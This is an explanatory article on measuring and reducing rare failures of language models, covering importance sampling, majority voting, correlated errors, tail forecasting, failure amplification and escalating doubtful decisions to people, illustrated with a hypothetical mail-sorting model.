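The deletion bug in Claude Code harmed only sessions that resumed after an idle hour. A model's own mistakes can be just as concentrated. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave three small models about 100,000 versions of the same school maths problem and found that most of a model's wrong answers could come from versions with one particular number in them. ("Five nines" means being right 99.999% of the time.)

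The researchers built nine templates from GSM8K, a set of word problems that most models now solve almost perfectly. Each template has blanks for names, objects and numbers, and a formula gives the right answer to every version. In one template, a juggler has some balls, a fraction of them are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. The model has to say how many blue golf balls there are. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and gpt-oss-20b (with low reasoning effort). Each model answered each version between 16 and 40 times. The researchers then drew several of those answers at random and took a majority vote, counting ties as wrong.

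On the juggling problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue, one of 31 possible fractions. If all the fractions were equally common, the model was more than 130 times as likely to fail on a version with 2/7 as on a version with another fraction. In one example with 84 golf balls, the model gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

The other models had different weak spots. On a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures came when the water part of the ratio was 1. It kept converting cups into teaspoons, which the problem didn't call for. On a problem about harvesting fruit, 81% of Gemini's failures came when the field measured 35 units. The names of the people in the problems made little difference.

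Nothing about 2/7 would make a tester suspect it. A test of 30 random versions would leave it out altogether 37% of the time.

### Drawing more tests from where the failures are

Random testing takes a very large number of cases to measure a rare failure. Kim and colleagues needed fewer because they drew more of the problems that resembled earlier failures, using a technique from the 1990s called the cross-entropy method. It works like this:

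1. Draw a batch of problems with every value of every blank equally likely, and record which ones the model gets wrong.
2. For each blank, work out how often each value appears among the failures.
3. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares.
4. Repeat with a new batch, for ten rounds in all. If a batch contains no failures, leave the probabilities alone.
5. Mix the final probabilities with the original ones, so that between 10% and 50% of problems still come from the original distribution.

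If 2/7 kept accounting for 82% of the failures, ten rounds would raise its share of the sample from 3% to about 55%.

The raw failure rate in such a sample is far too high, so each failure has to count for less. This correction is called importance sampling:

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(Zᵢ) × P(Zᵢ) / Q(Zᵢ)

Here μ̂ is the estimated failure probability, N is the number of problems drawn, and the sum runs over all of them. Zᵢ is the i-th problem, described by the values in its blanks. f(Zᵢ) is 1 if the majority vote got that problem wrong and 0 if it got it right. P(Zᵢ) is the problem's probability under the original distribution, and Q(Zᵢ) is its probability under the new one. A problem that comes up 17 times as often as before counts for a seventeenth as much when it fails, so on average the two effects cancel and the estimate equals the true rate. (In later rounds, step 2 uses the same weights.)

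The estimate is unbiased only if every problem that can fail has some chance of being drawn. Step 5 guarantees this and also keeps any single failure from dominating the result, because with a 10% mix no failure can have a weight above 10.

### Why one saving was 156 times and most were far smaller

The method matched the precision of random sampling with up to 156 times fewer problems. This largest reduction was for Gemini on the fruit-harvest problem with votes of 16 answers, and it fell to 83-fold when half the sample came from the original distribution. Nearly all the other reductions ranged from none to 17-fold. The comparison also uses the batch sizes that turned out best, which a tester wouldn't know in advance.

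The harvest problem was unusual because Gemini had essentially one fault: it could not reliably multiply 35 by 43. The published statistics imply that, with enough votes, nearly all remaining failures had the same field size and yield. Only one in 540 combinations of field size and yield gives 35 × 43, so nearly all random samples are wasted. With eight votes, random slips still caused some of the failures, and the saving was about threefold.

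The estimates are precise enough to separate models that look identical on an ordinary test. In one template, the model must work out the combined length of the remoras attached to a fish as a percentage of the fish's length. With votes of 16, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of versions, Gemini on 0.033% and Qwen on 0.061%. Each would more likely than not get a perfect score on 1,000 random versions, but at the mail sorter's volume these rates would mean 5, 7 and 12 errors a day.

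The ranking holds only for that template. On a problem about placing eggs on trays, Qwen made no errors with votes of 16, while gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.16% of versions.

### What the tester has to know about the inputs

The method needs inputs that a tester can describe with known parameters. In a template, the tester knows every blank, every value that can fill it and how likely each value is. Customers don't write from templates, so the shop would have to choose features, such as message length or the number of orders mentioned, and measure how common each value is.

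Suppose 1% of the mail mentions two orders, and the sorter gets 9% of those messages wrong but only 0.01% of the rest. The overall error rate is then about 0.1%. In 2,000 random messages, the shop would expect to find two errors, which is too few for a useful estimate. If half of the 2,000 messages mentioned two orders, the shop would expect to find about 90 errors among them, each with a weight of 0.02. The estimate would be as precise as one from about 9,400 random messages. This is less than a fivefold reduction in sample size, even though 1% of the mail causes 90% of the errors, because the other errors are still as hard to find.

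The shop might also miss the right feature. If the sorter fails when customers want to cancel an email rather than an order, a list of features such as length and language won't direct the sampling toward those messages. The method also learns each parameter separately, so it works less well for failures that depend on particular combinations of values.

Labelling is another obstacle, because a clerk has to read each message, whereas a formula can mark the maths problems automatically. The smallest batches in the study had 500 problems, and a clerk spending 30 seconds on each message would need about 42 hours to label ten rounds of that size. For free-form text, making failures more likely inside the model itself avoids the need to list parameters.

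Where the method works, engineers also learn which inputs cause failures. Kim and colleagues suggest using these inputs for extra training or adding a safeguard for them. For example, a calculator would fix the failure on 35 × 43.

### How far a majority vote can go

The simplest way to use repeated answers is to ask the model several times and take the most common one. Suppose the sorter always fails on 0.1% of messages and fails at random on the others, 0.9% of the time. With a single call, its error rate is

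0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009 ≈ 1.0%

A majority of three is wrong when at least two of the answers are wrong. If each answer is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, this happens with probability

3q²(1 − q) + q³

which is 0.024% when q is 0.9%. On the messages that always fail, all three answers are wrong, so the vote changes nothing. The total error rate is about 0.12%, and no number of votes can bring it below 0.1%.

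| Answers per message | Errors a day | Errors a day if all errors were random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 25 | 6 |
| 5 | 20.1 | 0.2 |
| More than 5 | 20 | Fewer still |

The last column is what an engineer would predict from the 1% error rate alone. With five answers, that prediction is too low by a factor of about 100.

Voting raises the error rate on messages that the model gets wrong more than half the time. If the model is wrong on a message 60% of the time, a majority vote of three samples is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 is wrong 79% of the time. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that, as the number of samples from one model grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

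When a model gives a one-word answer without reasoning, its most common answer is the most probable token. A large vote at temperature 1 therefore gives the same answers as a single call at temperature zero, but costs many times more. Voting is more useful when the model reasons first or can't be set to temperature zero.

Kim and colleagues' results show both random errors that voting removes and systematic ones that it doesn't:

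| Model and problem | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sugar and water | 0.295% | 0.074% | 0.020% |
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 0.870% | 0.127% | 0.095% |
| Qwen, fruit harvest | 0.440% | 0.350% | 0.308% |
| Qwen, dice | 12.5% | 9.1% | 7.2% |

Voting over 16 answers instead of 8 cut Qwen's failures by 73% on the sugar problem but by only 12% on the harvest problem. Some of the improvement comes from fewer ties, which count as failures.

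Errors that survive a vote are often misunderstandings. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, had models write many programs for each task and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. Their system returned a program only if its group was large enough, which cut the error rate on one benchmark from about 65% to 2%. They read the remaining wrong programs and found that the model had misread the task. The sorter made the same kind of mistake with "Please cancel my last email".

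### A million steps without an error

Voting can still achieve very high accuracy when errors are random. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Without voting, a model that errs once in 1,000 moves would typically go wrong in the first thousand or so.

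The system makes a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a complete strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the position that results. The system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and always gives the same wrong one otherwise, the right answer wins with probability

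1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 99.9% and a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, so the whole puzzle would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with only 35% for a lead of two. Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three, and GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't generate separate reasoning before it answers, solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

The system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Long answers usually came from confused, circular reasoning, and about 10% of them were wrong. Before they were discarded, the first two answers were both wrong on more steps than chance would explain. Discarding them reduced the number of such steps but barely changed the average error rate.

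Voting could correct the model's errors on this puzzle partly because each step is tiny and the prompt contains everything needed to get it right. Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step, which seems to have been true throughout. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. If even 0.1% of the steps had always failed, the full solution would have contained about 1,000 of them, and any one would have ruined it.

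Wrong answers could also split the vote. One step needed 18 votes because the model kept misreading a stack and putting disk 13 on disk 2. But two of the wrong answers recorded the resulting position differently, so they counted as separate candidates even though the move was the same. The mail sorter doesn't have this advantage, because every wrong vote on a cancellation is "no".

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. They chose the puzzle to test whether a model can carry out a known procedure for a very long time, not whether it can work out what to do.

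If the sorter in the example used the same rule with a lead of three, it would make about 3.05 calls per message, hardly more than the three needed for a simple majority vote of three. It would make a random error about once every two months, but it would still make 20 systematic errors a day.

For steps that keep failing, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes instead of repeating it. This could help the sorter if a failure depends on the exact wording of its instruction. Another option is to ask a different model, which helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

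### Programs written independently that failed together

Engineers had the same hope for conventional software in the 1970s and 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and the system runs them all and takes a majority vote. If three programs fail independently, each on 1 input in 1,000, the vote fails on about 3 inputs in a million.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

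Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while the reported test statistic implies about 126 such tests if the programs had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others had forgotten that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order.

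Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They concluded that a system that uses voting may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, but not that voting is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In the million-test run, at least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was to draw the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models.

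Voting still reduced the average number of failures in the million tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program average. Discarding it would have lowered that average to about 173, achieving much of the same improvement without voting. Voting did little to correct the shared mistake. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, about as often as a typical faulty program did alone.

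Results on other coding tasks are similar. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from 12 mostly small or older models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved without any failed test from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, this proportion fell to 24%. Their failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Telling the model to reason step by step or to be unconventional made almost no difference to which tests its programs failed, which is some evidence against relying on reworded prompts.

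### Votes from different models

Different models also share mistakes when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random wrong choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. This measure isn't informative for a yes-or-no decision, where two wrong answers always match, so the shop needs to know how often the models are wrong on the same messages.

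*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) comes closer to the sorter's task. It had nine models from seven families label short texts according to how one statement relates to another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel carried only as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. The formula for the effective number of tests, used earlier for repeated runs of one message, also applies to votes from several models. It gives an error correlation of about 0.39 for nine models with 2.2 effective votes, and at that correlation even a thousand models would amount to fewer than 2.6 votes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if every pair of models is equally correlated, adding models needn't bring the error rate to zero.

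A panel can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer did not always win the vote. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the weaker ones could outvote the best.

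The shop can check whether a second model would help before paying for it. Its corrections table contains messages the sorter got wrong, and an engineer can run other models on them. If a candidate also gets 60% of those messages wrong, no vote between the two will fix that 60%. The table contains only mistakes that somebody noticed, so a random sample of labelled mail would give a fairer comparison. However, at an error rate of 0.1%, a clerk would have to read about 1,000 messages to find each mistake.

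## Estimating failures too rare to count

If the sorter gives "yes" a probability of 1% on a message that should get "no", a single call will usually return "no" and the test will pass. Researchers have used the probabilities that models give to wrong answers to estimate failure rates too low for an ordinary test to detect.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely a behaviour is on each of 100 to 1,000 inputs and forecasts how likely it will be on the worst of up to 90,000 inputs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a bad answer to a fixed prompt, even if only one answer in 100,000 is bad.

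Failures can be rare across inputs or across repeated answers to the same input. Sorter B is always wrong on one message in 1,000, whereas Sorter A has a 1-in-1,000 chance of error each time it answers any message. A forecast of the worst input is aimed at problems like B's, while an estimate for a fixed prompt would measure A's.

### Forecasting the worst of 90,000 queries

In one experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write about 100,000 system prompts, each for an assistant in a field such as sales or medicine. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible answers, such as whether it would rather analyse data for a government agency's existing policies or help create new ones. The probability of choosing "new ones" varies with the system prompt, and the researchers wanted to forecast the highest probability among tens of thousands of system prompts after testing at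 most 1,000.

The method has five steps:

1. For each test query, find the probability p that the model shows the behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the share of all queries that score at least as high. Among 1,000 queries, S is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 1/100 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: ln S = aψ + b.
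5. To forecast the worst of n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a

The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as record floods. For many kinds of data, the distribution of the highest values in large samples approaches the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues justify this choice partly by analogy with how models improve during training, so the main argument for it is that it often fits the data.

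Suppose the shop finds the probability of "yes" for 1,000 messages that don't ask to cancel anything. The fitted line passes through 0.1% for one message in 100 and 1% for one in 1,000 (a is about −5.7 and b about −15.6). Extending it gives:

| Number of messages | Forecast probability of "yes" on the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |

This is the risk on a single message, not the sorter's error rate. To forecast the chance of at least one error in n messages, Jones and colleagues combine all n risks as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They use the line to estimate the risks for messages outside the test's range.

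If the sorter always takes the more probable answer, it makes a mistake only when the probability of "yes" passes 50%. The line reaches 50% at one message in 47 million, or one mistake in about six years. But that estimate extrapolates 47,000-fold from the 1,000 messages tested. The longest extrapolation that Jones and colleagues checked for the worst query was 900-fold, from 100 queries to 90,000.

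On the two-choice questions, the forecasts missed the true highest probability by 5 percentage points on average. The average miss was 14 points when no tested system prompt had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a forecast is most useful. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores missed by an average of 18 points in those cases.

The main experiments used requests that a model should refuse, and measured the probability that it would reply with one particular sentence. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000, and 72% of the time across all the sizes tested. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have missed by more than a factor of a thousand. About a third of all forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous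 kind of error.

### When the line bends

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the same forecast for replies that start with an offensive word, using real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chats. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they picked because the error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low, although they extrapolated only from 250 prompts to 2,050.

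They trace the errors to three sources. One is chance, because ten points don't fix a line precisely. This tends to make the forecast too high on average, even if the true tail is straight.

Curvature can also make the forecast wrong. The forecast is too low if high scores thin out more slowly than the line implies, and too high if they thin out faster, for example because the score is approaching a ceiling.

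The last source is a rare kind of input that the test didn't include. Suppose one message in 10,000 resembles "Please cancel my last email. I do want the order after all", and the sorter gives "yes" a 99% probability for each of them. A sample of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of containing none. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary messages, and the shop would forecast one mistake in six years when the sorter was making two a day.

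Comparing the test messages with the rest of the mail may not reveal the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the scores of two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference while their most extreme scores differ by any amount.

The researchers address this by training the model until its scores follow a line. In two artificial settings, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. The method requires a model that the tester can train, and the researchers tried it only on kinds of input similar to those in training.

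### Making a rare coding mistake common

A straightforward way to measure the failure rate for a fixed prompt is to send it many times and count the failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) does this with safety prompts. The method needs no special access, but at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, it takes an average of 100,000 answers to see one failure.

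Reichherzer and colleagues' main example is a model that completes a line of Python code. The line has to compare two secret tokens (here, passwords that programs exchange), and the model can write it in two ways:

```
return hmac.compare_digest(expected, supplied)   # safe
return expected == supplied                      # unsafe
```

An unsafe string comparison can stop at the first character that differs, so an attacker who times it may learn how much of a guess was right. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to write the safe version. Both before and after training, a sample of 2,000 answers typically contained no unsafe comparisons, so a test of that size couldn't show whether the training had helped. Counting failures directly took a few hundred thousand answers.

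Their alternative, ALE, begins by making the failure common. Training changed the probability of every possible next token, and ALE pushes those probabilities back the other way:

log p_α = log p_before + α × (log p_before − log p_after) − log Z

Here p_before and p_after are a token's probabilities before and after training, and Z rescales the results so they add up to 1. The formula gives the trained model at α = −1 and the original model at α = 0. Values of α above 0 give an artificial model that has moved away from the trained behaviour.

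Suppose one token decides between the two versions of the line, and the odds of the unsafe version are 1 to 1,000 before training and 1 to 10,000 after. Each increase of 1 in α then multiplies those odds by ten. The last column gives the estimate of the trained model's failure rate from each setting, found by taking the slope of the log failure rate there and extrapolating linearly to α = −1. The true rate is 0.010%.

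| α | Unsafe answers | Expected failures in 1,024 answers | Calculated rate for the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.010% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 10 | 0.010% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 93 | 0.017% |
| 3 | 50% | 512 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 91% | 931 | 32% |

The failure rate can't exceed 100%, so the curve flattens near that limit, and a line drawn from the flat part ends up far too high. But if α is too low, there are too few failures to measure. The best α is just before the curve starts to flatten, and that point differs for every trained model.

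### Choosing where to measure

ALE finds the bend without labelling any answers. It measures how far the amplified model's answers have moved from the original's using the KL divergence, which a program can calculate from the token probabilities alone. The divergence rises with α and levels off when nearly every answer is a failure.

The level at which the divergence stops rising is a clue to the original failure rate. If amplification changed only how often failures occur and left the answers otherwise unchanged, the divergence would level off at −ln q, where q is the original model's failure rate. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that is 6.9. ALE estimates a rough failure rate at each α from the observed level, then selects the highest α at which the logarithm of that rate is still rising steadily. Other changes in the answers distort the rough rate, so ALE uses it only to decide where to measure.

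In the token example, the researchers generated 128 unlabelled answers at each setting, and the procedure chose α = 4.5. They then generated 1,024 new answers at that setting and checked each one with a program, which found 124 unsafe comparisons, a failure rate of 12%.

### Reading off the original rate

An engineer could find the slope by labelling answers at several settings and fitting a line. Pernice and Aranguri (2026) did this in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, using Qwen 3 4B and a version of it that no longer refused requests. They needed up to 30 times fewer answers than direct sampling to tell which harmful prompts the original model would ever comply with. They note that the straight line is an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

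ALE gets the slope from a single setting. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that count as failures. For each failure in the batch, the token probabilities show how fast the logarithm of that answer's probability rises with α. The average over the sampled failures, s, estimates the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. If m of n answers fail at the chosen setting α*, the estimated rate at another setting β is

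(m/n) × exp((β − α*) × s)

with β = −1 for the trained model and β = 0 for the original. With the same number of labelled answers, this typically missed the direct count by a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for a line fitted to four settings.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, 29 from one-line expressions and 12 from complete functions in CWEval, a benchmark for secure code. ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts for 37 of the 41. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000, and the researchers say the method can estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Each batch had 1,024 labelled answers, plus about 2,000 unlabelled ones to choose the setting. In a related comparison on 49 rates, counting failures in 1,024 ordinary answers would have found none in 30 cases.

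The 41 rates include only failures common enough for a direct count to find at least five, so the experiment doesn't show how well ALE works on rarer ones. All 41 rates also come from short pieces of code written by one model.

The bend also affected a case where the procedure chose a setting at which 698 of 1,024 answers failed. The resulting estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high. ALE now gives no estimate if more than half the batch fails, but the researchers added this rule after making the direct count. With those two estimates included, 37 of 43 would have been within a factor of three. The rule is still sensible, because the table above shows why such a setting can't work.

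### Amplified failures of a different kind

The extrapolation also assumes that the failures in the amplified batch resemble the natural ones. A commenter on Pernice and Aranguri's post gives an example. Suppose a model calls its user a "numbskull" once in a million answers and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the less restrained version says only "numbskull". Amplification then makes only "numbskull" common, so the extrapolated rate of insults is one in a million when the true rate is eleven in a million.

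Something similar happened with a CWEval function that converts a settings file from one format to another. The training was meant to stop the model from loading the file with an unsafe command. In 100,000 answers from the trained model, the researchers counted eight failures. All eight used the safe command but didn't handle one type of error, which the benchmark's security test also counted as a failure. Only one of the eight matched a program in the amplified failures, and ALE's estimate was an eighth of the count. At an earlier stage of the same training, none of the natural failures had a match, yet the estimate was within 14% of the count, apparently by luck.

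Importance sampling, which reweights the amplified failures instead of extrapolating from them, is even more prone to this problem. On another function, its estimate was 77 times too low, while ALE's estimate from the same batch was only 31% too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls the problem under-coverage. If the important kind of failure appears in one amplified answer in 10,000, a batch of 1,024 will miss it 90% of the time, and the estimate will usually be too low without any sign of the error in the batch.

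In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without using a second one. They direct more of the sampling to partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure, judging this from the model's internal representations.

### From one prompt to all prompts

An accurate failure rate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the rate for a slightly different one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated failure rates for about 300 requests that a model should refuse and for 25 rewordings of each. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then reweighted the results. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling. For one request, the model Phi-4 had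 an estimated failure rate of about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

Angell and colleagues then combined the two kinds of estimate. They measured failure rates for 30% of the rewordings and used them to forecast the highest rate among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups. The test therefore shows little about new kinds of request.

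The sorter's overall error rate depends on both kinds of rarity. ALE's formulas also work for prompts drawn at random from a larger set, so in principle the shop could apply them to all its mail. However, the published evidence covers only fixed prompts.

### Who can use these methods

The methods differ mainly in how much of the model the tester has to be able to see:

| Method | What the tester needs |
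|---|---|
| Repeating a prompt and counting (Broadwater) | Ordinary calls, and enough of them to see failures |
| Forecasting the worst query (Jones and colleagues) | The probability of the behaviour on each query, from token probabilities or many repeated calls |
| Steering and reweighting (Angell and colleagues) | The model's weights |
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | The probabilities of all possible next tokens from two versions of a model, one trained to avoid the failure |

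Most users of hosted models can't meet the last two requirements. Providers don't release a model's weights or the version from before its safety training. Those that return token probabilities usually list only the most likely few. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an interface that gave at most five alternatives at each position, but ALE has to rescale the whole vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of tokens or more.

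Some newer hosted models return no token probabilities, and others, like GPT-5.4, return them only with reasoning off. In the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer wanted to use these probabilities to measure a classifier's confidence. Even with reasoning off, they came back empty whenever the developer required the answer to follow a set format.

The shop could still forecast its worst message by calling the model repeatedly. A hundred calls on each of 1,000 messages would take 100,000 calls, as many as the sorter makes in five days, and most probabilities below 1% would be estimated as zero. Jones and colleagues tried this approach with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 100 to 500 answers per query. Their forecasts for the worst of up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

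If the shop ran its own open model and had it answer without reasoning first, it could get the chance of a wrong answer to any message directly from the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". It wouldn't need ALE, which is useful when a failure can take many forms, as in a piece of code, or when the model reasons before it answers.

### Why an estimate is not a bound

Sampling 300,000 independent answers from the trained model and finding no failures would show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate on that prompt is at most about 1 in 100,000. ALE can produce a similar figure from 1,024 labelled answers, but only by assuming that the line stays straight. Sampling 1,024 answers directly and finding no failures would show only that the rate is at most about 3 in 1,000.

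Reichherzer and colleagues give a formula for how far off the estimate can be:

|ln(estimate / true rate)| ≤ |ln(measured rate / true rate at α*)| + Δ × (error in the slope) + CΔ²/2

Here Δ is the distance from the chosen setting back to the target, and C is the greatest curvature between them. The first two terms shrink as the batch grows, but the last one doesn't. In the token example, Δ is 5.5, so a curvature of only 0.1 could make the estimate wrong by a factor of 4.5. The batch provides an estimate of the curvature only at the chosen setting, so nobody can calculate the limit from the data.

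The usual error margins don't solve this. For the file-conversion function where ALE's estimate was eight times too low, the 95% interval ran from 6% to 26% of the directly counted rate. The interval accounts for random variation in the batch and the count, but not for kinds of failure missing from the batch.

The forecast of the worst query has the same weakness. Schwarzer and Niekum consider a tester who knows that high scores are at most, say, three times as common in use as in the test. The tester can allow for this by forecasting for three times as many queries, but the result still isn't an upper confidence bound.

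An estimate can still help a team decide how large a direct test to run. If ALE gives a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, then 3,000 ordinary answers should contain about three failures, so a small test is enough to check the estimate. If it gives 1 in 100,000, a test of that size is far too small.

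## Sending doubtful decisions to a person and auditing the rest

A test or an estimate gives the shop a rough idea of how often the sorter errs, but the sorter still acts on 20,000 messages a day. The shop can limit the harm by having a clerk decide the messages the model is least sure about, and by checking a random sample of the rest. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) describes a way to choose which decisions to pass on, with a statistical guarantee about the ones the model keeps.

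Their system is a model judge that predicts which of two answers to a question, or two summaries of a text, people would prefer. If a cheap model's confidence is too low, the system passes the pair to a stronger, more expensive model. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no answer. In the mail sorter, a clerk would take over at that point.

### Measuring confidence

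The simplest measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own answer, but Jung and colleagues found it was usually too high. On one set of comparisons, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people 72% of the time, and its probabilities were off by an average of 22 percentage points.

Their alternative is to prompt the model five times to predict a human annotator's next choice, each time showing it five choices by a different annotator. The system then averages the probabilities the model gives each answer. If the five prompts give answer A probabilities of 90%, 80%, 95%, 40% and 70%, the system chooses A with a confidence of 75%. This method cut the average error in GPT-4-turbo's confidence from 22 percentage points to just under 10.

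Most of the improvement doesn't seem to depend on imitating real people. When the researchers replaced the annotators' choices with random ones, the error was still only 11 points. It was also about 11 points when every prompt used the majority's choices, so a shop with only one label per message could use the method too.

### Setting the threshold

A confidence of 75% doesn't mean that the answer is right 75% of the time, so the threshold has to come from cases that people have labelled. Jung and colleagues used 500 in their main experiments. The procedure has four steps:

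1. Choose α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and δ, the acceptable chance of ending up with a threshold that breaks this limit.
2. Start with a very strict threshold. Among the labelled cases that reach it, count how often the judge disagrees with people.
3. Calculate the exact upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate, at confidence 1 − δ. This is the same calculation as for a test suite with some failures.
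4. If the bound is no higher than α, lower the threshold a little and repeat. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

Suppose α and δ are both 10%, and the 500 cases give these results at three thresholds:

| Confidence of at least | Cases | Disagreements | Measured rate | 90% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 3 | 3% | 6.6% |
| 85% | 200 | 12 | 6% | 8.8% |
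| 75% | 300 | 27 | 9% | 11.5% |

The system would use a threshold of 85%, because at 75% the measured rate is below 10% but the bound is not. At 85%, the judge would answer about 40% of cases, a share researchers call its coverage.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

The probability 1 − δ refers to the draw of the labelled cases. With δ at 10%, up to one team in ten that follows the procedure will draw an unlucky set of cases that makes its threshold too loose, and won't be able to tell from the results. The guarantee also covers only the average over all answered cases, so a sorter could meet it and still get most messages that mention two orders wrong.

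When several models work in sequence, each gets its own threshold, set using the cases that the earlier models passed to it. With three models, each threshold is allowed to fail with probability at most δ/3, so the chance that any of them fails is at most δ.

Five hundred cases are enough for a target of 10% disagreement but not for the mail sorter. Even if the judge agreed with people on all 500, the 90% upper bound on disagreement would be 0.46%, or up to 83 errors in 18,000 decisions. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the shop would need a clerk to check about 2,300 confident answers and find no errors, or about 3,000 for 95% confidence.

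### Coverage and agreement

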